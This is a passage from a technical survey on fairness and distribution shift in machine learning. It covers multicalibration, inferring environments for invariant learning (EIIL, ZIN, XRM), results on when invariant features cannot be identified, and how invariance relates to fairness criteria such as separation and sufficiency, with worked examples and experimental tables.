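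$$\big|\mathbb E[f(X)-Y\mid X\in S]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }S\in\mathcal C$$

Multicalibration requires this separately at each score $v$, apart from a small share of each group:

$$\big|\mathbb E[Y\mid X\in S,\ f(X)=v]-v\big|\le\alpha$$

Ordinary calibration for a few protected groups allows discrimination within them. A lender could score everyone in a poor community at its average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would refuse loans to all its creditworthy members. Multicalibration forbids this if a rule in $\mathcal C$ can pick out those members.

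The algorithm for multiaccuracy is a loop of auditing and correcting:

1. Predict 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search $\mathcal C$ for a group whose average prediction differs from its average outcome by more than $\alpha$.
3. Shift all the predictions in that group by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

For multicalibration, the search covers the members of each group who have similar scores. With exact measurements, each correction lowers the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least $\alpha^2\gamma$. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the loop must end. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, multiaccuracy takes at most 1,000 corrections.

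The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the search in step 2 can be very slow. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a problem for which no generally efficient method is known. One can make any existing predictor multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy, adding at most $6\alpha$ to its mean squared error, whereas enforcing separation can reduce accuracy much more.

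In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) replaced the exhaustive search with an auditor, an ordinary learning algorithm that tries to predict the model's errors. They tested it on a network that infers gender from photographs. The auditor received a compressed version of each image but no race labels. In a collection where 4.9% of the people were black, the error rate fell from 20.4% to 8.2% for black women and from 23.1% to 11.3% for women overall, but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. They prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it allows an audited group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin. They report an overall error of 4.1% after the corrections, but the figures for men and women imply 4.9%, compared with 5.4% before.

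The improvement was larger on a second collection of images. The corrections reduced the network's error on dark-skinned women from 39.8% (35 of 88) to 12.5% (11 of 88). The images that the auditor scored as most affected were all of women in the first round and all of dark-skinned women in the second. The auditor was not given skin colour, but the creators of the collection had deliberately balanced it by gender and skin type. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same images reduced the error further, to 6.8%, though this requires access to the network's internals.

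These guarantees cover a protected group only as well as the available features identify it. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population, and its membership differs from that of the closest group in $\mathcal C$ by 2% of the population. Even if the average error is zero in the closest group, it can be as high as 20 percentage points in the protected group. Multicalibration also does not correct unfair outcomes in the data, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stress.

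### When the population changes

A predictor that is right on average in many groups should remain right when their proportions change. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used this idea to estimate averages in populations that differ from the one that supplied the data. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates new weights for each target population. They instead trained one multicalibrated predictor, which performs about as well.

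The argument assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the inputs does not. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the target population divided by its frequency in the source. Then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{target}}[f(X)-Y]=\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(f(X)-Y)\big]$$

If older people make up 20% of the source and 40% of the target, and nothing else differs, $w$ is 2 for older people and 0.75 for everyone else. A predictor that is right on average for both age groups is also right on average for any mix of the two. In general, the class $\mathcal C$ has to include numerical weights as well as groups, and the guarantee applies to every shift whose $w$ is in $\mathcal C$.

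Later work extends the result to other kinds of prediction. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) covers medical studies in which some patients leave before the outcome is known. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) covers predicted quantiles, such as the value that 90% of outcomes should fall below. It bounds the error in the target by $\alpha/\mathbb E[h]$, where $h$ is the function in the class that describes the shift. If the target consists only of a group that was 2% of the source, $\mathbb E[h]$ is 0.02 and the bound is $50\alpha$.

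*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond correct averages and proves that, with a rich enough class, a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error in every population that covariate shift can produce. The theorem is too demanding to use directly, because it requires a multicalibration error below $4\times10^{-17}$ to keep the excess error below 0.03 for a predictor with ten possible outputs.

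Their second result concerns concept shift, where the relation between inputs and label changes, as it does for colour in Coloured MNIST. Here they let the weights depend on the label as well as the inputs. Weighting the pooled data by $p_e(x,y)/p(x,y)$, the frequency of an example in environment $e$ divided by its pooled frequency, reproduces the distribution of environment $e$. Multicalibration with these weights therefore means calibration in every environment, which Wald and colleagues had shown to be equivalent to invariance. Wu and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds approximately.

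When the weights depend only on the inputs, the true probability of the label always satisfies multicalibration. If they also depend on the label, there may be no predictor that satisfies it. For example, if the weight is the label itself, only a predictor that never makes a mistake does. One therefore has to decide which changes in the relation between inputs and label to guard against. If the environments are known, they determine this choice. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues weight each example by the squared error of an ordinary model, a signal much like the one Just Train Twice uses.

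The method was tested on three regression tasks. When predicting incomes in unseen data, with occupations as environments, its root mean squared error was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ERM and 0.455 for the next-best method. For poverty maps, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for ERM, with a standard error of 0.07. Predicting a ship's power consumption was the only task without environment labels. The method's error was 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the best competitors, but the standard errors were around 0.2. Only the income result shows a clear advantage over other robust methods.

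### How the guarantees compare

| Method | Guarantee | Groups | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO without demographics | A ceiling on average loss | Every group above a minimum size | Any population that could be such a group |
| Adversarial reweighting | None proved | Those a simple model can recognise from inputs and labels | None proved |
| Multicalibration | Scores correct on average, within $\alpha$ | Every large enough group in a class computable from the inputs | Covariate shift with weights in the class |
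| Inferred partition (EIIL) | None in general; maximum contrast if the reference model uses only the spurious feature | The two inferred environments | Changes in the spurious feature's relation to the label, even a reversal |

Coloured MNIST shows why a valid guarantee may not help. In the pooled training data, colour is wrong for 15% of images and shape for 25%. At test, colour is wrong for 90%, six times as often, so the test images resemble a group that makes up a sixth of the training data. In any group at least that large, a classifier that uses only colour is wrong on at most 90% of images. A classifier that uses only shape could be wrong on all of them, because the images with flipped labels could fill such a group. Minimising the highest possible error rate in such groups therefore favours colour, even though the colour classifier is wrong on 90% of the test images and the shape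 classifier on only 25%.

Multicalibration over the inputs does not help either. The best possible predictor on the pooled data is multicalibrated for every group one can compute from the images, yet it predicts from colour whenever colour and shape disagree. EIIL did well on this dataset only because its reference model relied on colour, whereas the ceilings hold whichever feature a model uses.

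## Why pooled data cannot settle which features are invariant

To find a partition that exposes the spurious feature, EIIL and similar methods assume something about that feature, usually that a network learns it first. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because two processes can produce identical pooled data but have different invariant features.

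### One dataset, two explanations

Their counterexample is a stripped-down Coloured MNIST, with a label and two binary features that one can think of as shape and colour. In the pooled data, the features agree with the label at these rates:

| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Suppose shape is the invariant feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour depends only on the label and chance, and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If the environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled data. Both features then agree with the label in $0.75\times0.85=63.75\%$ of cases, only shape in $0.75\times0.15=11.25\%$, only colour in $0.25\times0.85=21.25\%$, and neither in $0.25\times0.15=3.75\%$.

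Now suppose colour is the invariant feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Shape's average is 75%, so the four products are the same as before.

With environment labels, we could tell these processes apart. If shape is invariant, both features agree with the label in 60% of cases in one environment and 67.5% in the other. If colour is invariant, they do so in 68% and 59.5%. Each pair averages 63.75%, so pooling removes the difference. A few hundred labelled examples from each environment would be enough to see which feature's agreement rate changes by ten points. Without environment labels, even unlimited data would not help, because both processes produce the same pooled distribution.

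The choice matters a great deal if the spurious feature's correlation with the label then reverses, as in the Coloured MNIST test, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only shape scores 75% if shape is the invariant feature, but 10% if colour is. Even someone who knew both possible tests, but not which one to expect, could not find a compromise that guarantees more than about 55% on both.

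### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this to any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label. For any such distribution, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. Let $X_v$ be the invariant feature and $X_s$ the spurious one. The new process first draws $X_s$, then draws $Y$ with the probabilities that the pooled data give for $Y$ at that value of $X_s$, and finally draws $X_v$ given both. Since

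$$P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)=P(x_v,x_s,y)$$

the result is the original distribution, but now $X_s$ is the cause of the label. To get environments in which $X_v$ varies, one can usually split the last factor into two different distributions that average to it, just as 75% splits into 80% and 70%.

The new process need not be plausible. If $X_s$ is the background of a photograph and $Y$ is the kind of bird in it, the theorem allows a process that generates the kind of bird from the background. People reject that explanation because they know things about birds that the pooled data do not contain. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the result and compare it with a familiar problem in causal inference, where different causal structures can produce the same observations.

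### The mirrored digits

Lin and colleagues then built a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. The pooled training data follow the same distribution as before, but in the test data shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
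| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well in both cases. EIIL scored 53 points higher than ERM when shape was invariant, but 62 points lower when colour was invariant. In both cases, EIIL's reference model relied on colour and its final model learned not to use colour.

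The scores in the two columns are related as the theorem predicts. A classifier that follows colour in 93% of the images where colour and shape disagree would score about 14.5% on one test and 80% on the other, as ERM did. Training accuracy was also nearly the same on both datasets for every method without environment labels. For EIIL it was 72.5% and 74.0%, so a user could not have told from training accuracy that the second model would fail.

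Pezeshki and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment with XRM, which infers environments from mistakes on held-out examples. They varied both which feature was invariant and which one predicted the label better. The table below gives test accuracy in per cent, and XRM supplies the groups for Group DRO. The first two rows have the same pooled data, and so do the last two.

| Invariant feature and its agreement with the label | Spurious feature in the two training environments | ERM | XRM | Invariant feature alone |
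|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% | Colour, 80% and 90% | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Colour, 85% | Shape, 80% and 70% | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Shape, 85% | Colour, 70% and 80% | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Colour, 75% | Shape, 80% and 90% | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM did better than ERM whenever the invariant feature was shape, which is harder for a network to learn, and worse whenever it was colour. The strength of the features did not change this pattern.

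The individual scores are harder to explain. A procedure that uses only the pooled data should produce the same classifier for the first two rows, apart from chance. A classifier that scores 57% on the second row's test can score at most 54% on the first row's, but XRM scored 57% and 71% respectively. Some other part of the procedure, such as the choice of settings, must have differed between the runs.

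### What time or place can add

Lin and colleagues' way out is to use an additional variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone. It solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{w_k\}}\ \mathcal R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w,\Phi)-\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

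The first term is the ordinary loss of a shared classifier $w$ on the representation $\Phi$. Each bracket is how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier $w_k$. If the relation between $\Phi$ and the label is the same in every environment, separate classifiers do not lower the loss, so the penalty is zero. The partition is chosen to make the penalty large, and the representation to keep the total small. EIIL instead chooses its partition once, using a fixed reference model.

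ZIN finds the invariant features under two conditions. Let $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains given the quantities after the bar, measured as the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss.

1. No partition based on $Z$ adds information about the label to what the invariant features already provide: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some partition does add information: $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some $C>0$.

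The theorem also needs some technical assumptions, for example that the classifier is flexible enough and that each feature contains information the others lack.

In the counterexample with shape invariant, suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first half of the year and 90% in the second. The date satisfies both conditions, because it does not improve predictions from shape but does lower the best loss from colour alone, though only from 0.423 to 0.413. A classifier that uses both features has a loss of 0.354, compared with 0.562 for shape alone, and its penalty is only 0.0085. ZIN therefore selects shape alone only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.

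Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, some partition makes an invariant feature look unstable, and the method selects a representation that omits invariant information. If the second fails, including some spurious feature improves the predictions without incurring a penalty. These results concern ZIN's objective, and a method with different assumptions might still succeed where ZIN cannot.

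### Why the partition must not depend freely on the label

If $Z$ included the label, the partition could split the data by label, as the least useful version of EIIL's binned shortcut does. Then $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))$ would be zero, so the first condition would fail unless the invariant features already predicted the label perfectly. Lin and colleagues prove that this condition also fails if the partition can depend on the input and label together, or can assign each example separately.

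Creager and colleagues let the probability of each environment depend on $(x_i,y_i)$, so this result applies to EIIL. EIIL can still succeed when its reference model relies on the spurious feature, as on Coloured MNIST. But a partition of this form can also make an invariant feature look unstable, as happened when colour was invariant.

The first condition also rules out some variables that seem suitable. Hospitals are a standard example of environments, but a cancer centre receives patients because they have cancer, so knowing that a scan came from there would make cancer more likely even after accounting for everything relevant in the image. Lin and colleagues require $Z$ to be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, and any connection between them to run through the invariant features.

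Applying this rule requires causal knowledge, because checking the first condition directly would require knowing the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. Using auxiliary data therefore replaces an assumption about how networks learn with one about how the data arose. Assumptions about how the data arose are often easier to discuss with someone who knows the subject.

### Results with auxiliary data

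On synthetic data that changed over time, ZIN nearly matched IRM, which was given the true environments. In one setting, the invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. The worst test accuracy was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. The spurious feature agreed with the label about 85% of the time overall, so it was a weaker predictor than the invariant feature. When the spurious feature was much stronger than the invariant one, EIIL did far better than ERM.

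Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on real data. On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person is smiling, and they selected the data so that smiling was spuriously related to gender. ZIN received up to seven other annotated attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". To predict house prices, they trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on those built from 1951 to 2000, with the year of construction as $Z$.

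| Method | Information about environments | CelebA, worst accuracy (%) | House prices, worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6 | 0.67 |
| EIIL | None | 50.5 | 1.39 |
| ZIN | Seven attributes; year built | 67.3 | 0.48 |
| IRM | Gender; decade built | 75.0 | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | Gender; decade built | 58.1 | 1.01 |

ZIN closed most of the gap between ERM and IRM on CelebA. With one attribute it did no better than ERM, but with four it reached 63.5%. On house prices it also beat IRM, whose environments were five ten-year spans. Adding the year to EIIL's input slightly raised its error.

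CelebA is not a clean test of the theory. One of the seven attributes, "high cheekbones", is plausibly an effect of the label, since smiling raises the cheeks. Another experiment gives a better idea of how much such a violation can reduce accuracy. When classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN scored 66.1% on an unseen continent with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate helping to predict land cover directly. EIIL scored 64.8% without either, so auxiliary data do not always give a large advantage.

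### Looking for the extra variable inside the input

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, remove the need to choose $Z$. They look for a part of the input that is independent of the label and use it to divide the data. In a photograph, this might be an aspect of the lighting that is unrelated to the photograph's subject but affects how the background looks.

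The proof makes two assumptions that link a causal graph to the data. The Markov property means that variables the graph separates are independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, and it rules out independence that arises only because effects cancel. Under these assumptions, a variable that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Given the label's direct causes, such a variable provides no further information about the label, so ZIN's first condition holds. The method also needs the variable, which is part of the input, to be informative enough to expose every spurious feature.

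The argument relies heavily on faithfulness. In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, the variable is whether shape and colour agree. They agree in 67.5% of cases for either label, so this variable is independent of the label. But dividing the data by it makes shape look unstable even though shape is the invariant feature, because shape is right in 94% of cases where the two features agree and in only 35% of cases where they disagree. Independence in the pooled data is therefore not enough by itself, particularly if a neural network can construct any variable from the input.

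Tan and colleagues tested one version that selects existing features and another that learns new ones. Without any auxiliary data, both had a worst squared error of about 0.43 on house prices, better than ZIN's 0.48. Both also beat ZIN on land cover, with 68.3%. On CelebA, the version that learns features reached 60.3%, but the one that selects them scored 45.7%, slightly below ERM, possibly because the existing features didn't include the extra variable it needed.

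### Other assumptions, and the case of graphs

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) infers environments and invariant features together. The method is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor if it is given suitable environments, and to find suitable environments if it is given that predictor. This does not establish that it finds both when it starts with neither. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* instead assumes a particular graphical model, in which the features that vary have a different relation to the label in each environment.

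The same problem arises for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, where the aim is to find the part of each graph whose relation to the label is stable. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result. Two sets of training environments can have the same pooled distribution but different invariant parts, so any algorithm fails on at least one of them.

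Chen and colleagues then propose two assumptions. Variation sufficiency requires the relation between each spurious part and the label to differ between at least two training environments. Variation consistency requires the same part, either invariant or spurious, to be more strongly related to the label in every environment. As stated, the second assumption does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues say it does, because both explanations of the data satisfy it. If shape is invariant and agrees with the label 75% of the time, colour is stronger in both environments, at 80% and 90%. If colour is invariant and agrees 85% of the time, it is again stronger in both, because shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time.

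Their theorem needs a further condition to distinguish spurious features from invariant ones. An assistant model divides the graphs into those it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and for any given label, the spurious parts in the two sets must have nothing in common. In the digit example, an assistant that relies on colour could meet this condition when colour is spurious but not when shape is. The condition therefore reintroduces an assumption about what the assistant model learns.

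The method did well in their experiments. On artificial graphs in which the invariant part agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. It also worked when the invariant part was stronger, scoring 84.3% when the agreement rates were 80% and 60%. But none of the four artificial datasets was the mirror image of another, so the experiment did not test the case in the impossibility result. On eight more realistic datasets, the method averaged 73.6% and ERM 65.8%. Most of that gain came from a graph version of Coloured MNIST. On the other seven, the method averaged 74.3% and ERM 72.1%.

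### Environments that are too alike

Even with true environment labels and unlimited data, the invariant features can remain unidentifiable if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. When the spurious features do behave differently, the number of examples needed in one of their models grows with the inverse square of the difference. In the counterexample, if colour agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty for using colour alone would be about 25 times smaller. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

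Zhou and colleagues also construct cases with only two environments where an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. This result assumes that a related search problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case.

There can also be several invariant sets of variables. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), adding other variables to the direct causes of the label keeps the relation invariant, provided that none of them is an effect of the label. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set only if the environments meet two conditions. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for a linear model, in which differences between environments can settle questions that uniform data leave open.

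With a continuous variable such as time, one must also decide how finely to divide it into environments. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) considers the extreme case in which every example is its own environment. Risk extrapolation, which equalises the environments' losses, can then fail to identify the invariant feature with probability at least one quarter, because a single example gives a very noisy estimate of an environment's loss. ZIN avoids this by grouping times into a small number of environments, two by default.

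### How far simplicity carries

Pezeshki and colleagues defend XRM for problems where the model should ignore the feature it learns fastest, since such features are often spurious. That is a reasonable working assumption for many image datasets. For example, a network can recognise water from colour and texture but needs more detail to tell a duck from a pheasant.

Some theory supports the first part of the assumption, that a network will learn the spurious feature early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition

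$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is how often the spurious feature matches the label. At $\alpha=0.95$, the spurious feature has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the intended one. At $\alpha=0.6$, it has to be five times as strong. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-layer network: spurious features with little noise dominate its output early on.

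But networks do not always learn a simpler feature well before a more complex one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s, which let them set the complexity of each feature precisely. For some kinds of feature, the network learned the spurious one well before the intended one, but for features built up in layers from simple parts to more complex ones, it learned both at the same time. The early mistakes then no longer identify the minority examples, and Qiu and colleagues show that methods such as Just Train Twice can fail completely. They consider layered features more representative of real data.

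The assumption can also be wrong about which feature is spurious. In a medical record, a laboratory value may be both the easiest feature to learn and the most reliable. Training on the pooled data can show that a network learns this value first, but not whether its relation to the disease would hold at another hospital.

People can sometimes tell which features are invariant by looking at the inferred environments. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no environment labels. XRM put planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes in one environment, and less typical pictures of planes and deer in the other. A person looking at these pictures can recognise the background as spurious, but only by using knowledge that the dataset does not contain.

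## Which fairness criterion invariance delivers

Even if the search for environments succeeds and the new model relies only on invariant features, its fairness depends on which equality holds between protected groups. IRM's constraint is the same equation as sufficiency only when the environments are the protected groups, and inferred environments seldom are. The criterion that holds between protected groups, such as men and women, can therefore differ from the one that training enforced between environments. Which criterion holds between the groups depends on how the data were generated.

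### When the label and the group both shape the input

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study anti-causal prediction, in which a model infers a cause from its effect. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia ($Y$) and the patient's sex ($V$) both affect the image ($X$). Pneumonia and sex don't affect each other, but they may be correlated in one hospital's data.

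The correlation between sex and pneumonia may differ at another hospital. Makar and D'Amour consider all populations with the same overall share of pneumonia patients and the same distribution of images for each combination of sex and diagnosis. Only the proportions of men and women among ill and healthy patients vary. A model is risk invariant if its expected loss is the same in all these populations.

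Separation guarantees risk invariance. Let $R_{vy}$ be the average loss for people in group $v$ with label $y$, where $v$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. These four numbers do not change between populations. If $m_{ty}$ is the share of women among people with label $y$ in population $t$, the total risk there is

$$R_t=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}P(Y=y)\Big[m_{ty}\,R_{1y}+(1-m_{ty})\,R_{0y}\Big]$$

Under separation, predictions for people with the same label do not depend on their group, so neither do the losses, and $R_{0y}=R_{1y}$. The two weights in the bracket add up to 1, so the bracket equals this common value whatever the mix.

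For example, suppose a model misses 5% of pneumonia cases in women and 40% in men. If 95% of the pneumonia patients are women, it misses 6.75% of all cases. If half are women, it misses 22.5%. A model that misses 10% of cases in each sex misses 10% overall, whatever the proportion of women.

For yes-or-no predictions scored by counting mistakes, the converse also holds, because the risk can stay constant at every mixture only if $R_{0y}=R_{1y}$ for both labels. For predicted probabilities, risk invariance is weaker than separation. Suppose a model gives every woman with pneumonia a probability of 0.6, but half the men with pneumonia 0.9 and the other half 0.4. The average cross-entropy loss is the same for ill women and ill men, because $0.9\times0.4=0.6\times0.6$. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model detects every ill woman and only half the ill men.

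### The best risk-invariant predictor

Makar and D'Amour show that the best risk-invariant predictor does satisfy separation. They assume that one part of the image, $X^*$, captures everything about it that pneumonia affects, and that sex does not influence this part. The best risk-invariant predictor is then

$$f^*(X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X^*]$$

Among patients with the same diagnosis, $X^*$ does not depend on sex, so $f^*$ satisfies separation and is risk invariant. No other risk-invariant predictor is better. In a population where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, the rest of the image can reveal the patient's sex but nothing more about pneumonia, so $f^*$ is the best predictor of any kind. Any other risk-invariant predictor has at least as high a loss there, and therefore in every other population, because each predictor's loss is the same in all of them. This optimality result comes from *Causally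 motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022).

The same predictor violates independence whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex. In the training data for Makar and D'Amour's experiment, 30% of all patients have pneumonia, but the sampling rates imply that 79% of women and 5% of men have it. If $f^*$ averages 0.65 for ill patients and 0.15 for healthy ones, its average is 0.55 for women and 0.17 for men.

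It also violates sufficiency between the sexes. By Bayes' rule, 90% of the women with a score of 0.5 in those training data have pneumonia, but only 10% of the men do. A model that also used sex would be more accurate on these data, so separation lowers accuracy there. But the accuracy of $f^*$ does not fall when the mix changes.

IRM's constraint matches sufficiency, but a predictor that satisfies it across hospitals can also satisfy separation across the sexes. If the environments are hospitals with different mixes of men and women, a given value of $f^*$ means the same probability of pneumonia in each hospital, so $f^*$ satisfies IRM's constraint.

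The same is true of an inferred partition on Waterbirds. In a perfect version of EIIL's split into usual and unusual backgrounds, waterbirds make up 23% of each environment. A model that relied only on the bird would satisfy the invariance constraint across this split. Across backgrounds, it would satisfy separation but fail sufficiency, because 85% of the birds over water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of those over land. Using the two backgrounds as IRM's environments would therefore rule this model out.

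These results assume that $X^*$ can be recovered from the image, that every combination of sex and diagnosis appears in training, and that the attribute and the label affect the input more or less separately. Makar and D'Amour consider the last assumption plausible for sex and pneumonia, but not for age and heart conditions, because heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

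### Chest X-rays with a misleading correlation

Makar and D'Amour selected 21,232 studies from CheXpert, all showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They left many healthy women out of the training data, so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men 90% of the healthy ones. They then tested on six mixtures, in which these shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

They compared an ordinary network with three networks trained with a penalty for differences between the sexes in the distribution of features. The first penalty compared all women with all men, which enforces independence. The second compared women with men separately among patients with pneumonia and healthy patients, which enforces separation directly. The third compared all women with all men after reweighting the data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, which gives each ill man a weight of 6.6 and each ill woman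 a weight of 0.38.

The ordinary network did best on the training mixture, but got worse quickly as the mixture changed. The network trained with the reweighted penalty lost some accuracy on the training mixture, but did best on the mixtures least like it. Across the four networks, smaller differences in error between the sexes went with a more stable loss. This pattern did not hold for independence. The network trained for independence had more equal average predictions than the reweighted one, but a less stable loss. It had learned to use sex in the opposite direction, to offset the difference in prevalence.

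The direct penalty for separation worked less well than the reweighted one, although both have the same aim. Each training step used 64 images, which on average included 17 of women with pneumonia but only two of men with it, so comparisons between the two groups were very noisy. Reweighting avoids splitting the images by diagnosis, but Makar and D'Amour warn that very large weights can make it unstable too.

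In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. They removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer, then trained models to hide the protected attribute either overall or among people with the same label. The table gives three of the seven results. A gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) suggests that sufficiency fails.

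| Dataset and training | AUC | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Adult, hidden overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Adult, hidden within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS, hidden overall | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| COMPAS, hidden within each label | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
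| X-rays (edema), ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| X-rays (edema), hidden overall | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| X-rays (edema), hidden within each label | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Hiding the attribute within each label reduced the gap in error rates on six of the seven tasks and lowered AUC by at most 0.03. On the seventh, one group had fewer than 80 examples for measuring the gap. The gap in precision grew on six tasks, as expected from the conflict with sufficiency. Hiding the attribute overall widened the gap in error rates on four tasks but narrowed it on the other three. None of the methods hid the attribute completely, which may help explain the mixed results.

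Separation also holds up better than independence when the groups' prevalences change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a model with equal error rates across groups keeps them equal when the share of positive labels in each group changes, provided that the distribution of features within each group and label stays the same. Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal prevalence and tested them on groups with unequal prevalence. The gap in positive predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for models trained for independence, while the gap in error rates for models trained for separation stayed small, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

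### The penalty has to match the causal direction

The link between causal structure and these criteria goes back to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They define invariance for individual predictions. Let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if an irrelevant attribute $Z$ had taken the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect.

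Nobody observes both versions of the same input, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for the data we can observe. Suppose a model must predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, without depending on the film's genre. This is anti-causal prediction, because the rating influences the text. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, good predictions will be correlated with genre, because ratings are. The correlation disappears among films with the same rating, so the invariant predictor satisfies separation.

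Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful, without depending on its sentiment. Here the text causes the label. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than other reviewers, and book buyers may give more "helpful" votes than other buyers, so sentiment and helpfulness are correlated. The invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that sentiment does not affect. That part is statistically independent of sentiment, so the predictor satisfies independence. If the correlation instead arises because sentiment and helpfulness affect which reviews enter the dataset, the predictor satisfies separation, given some further assumptions.

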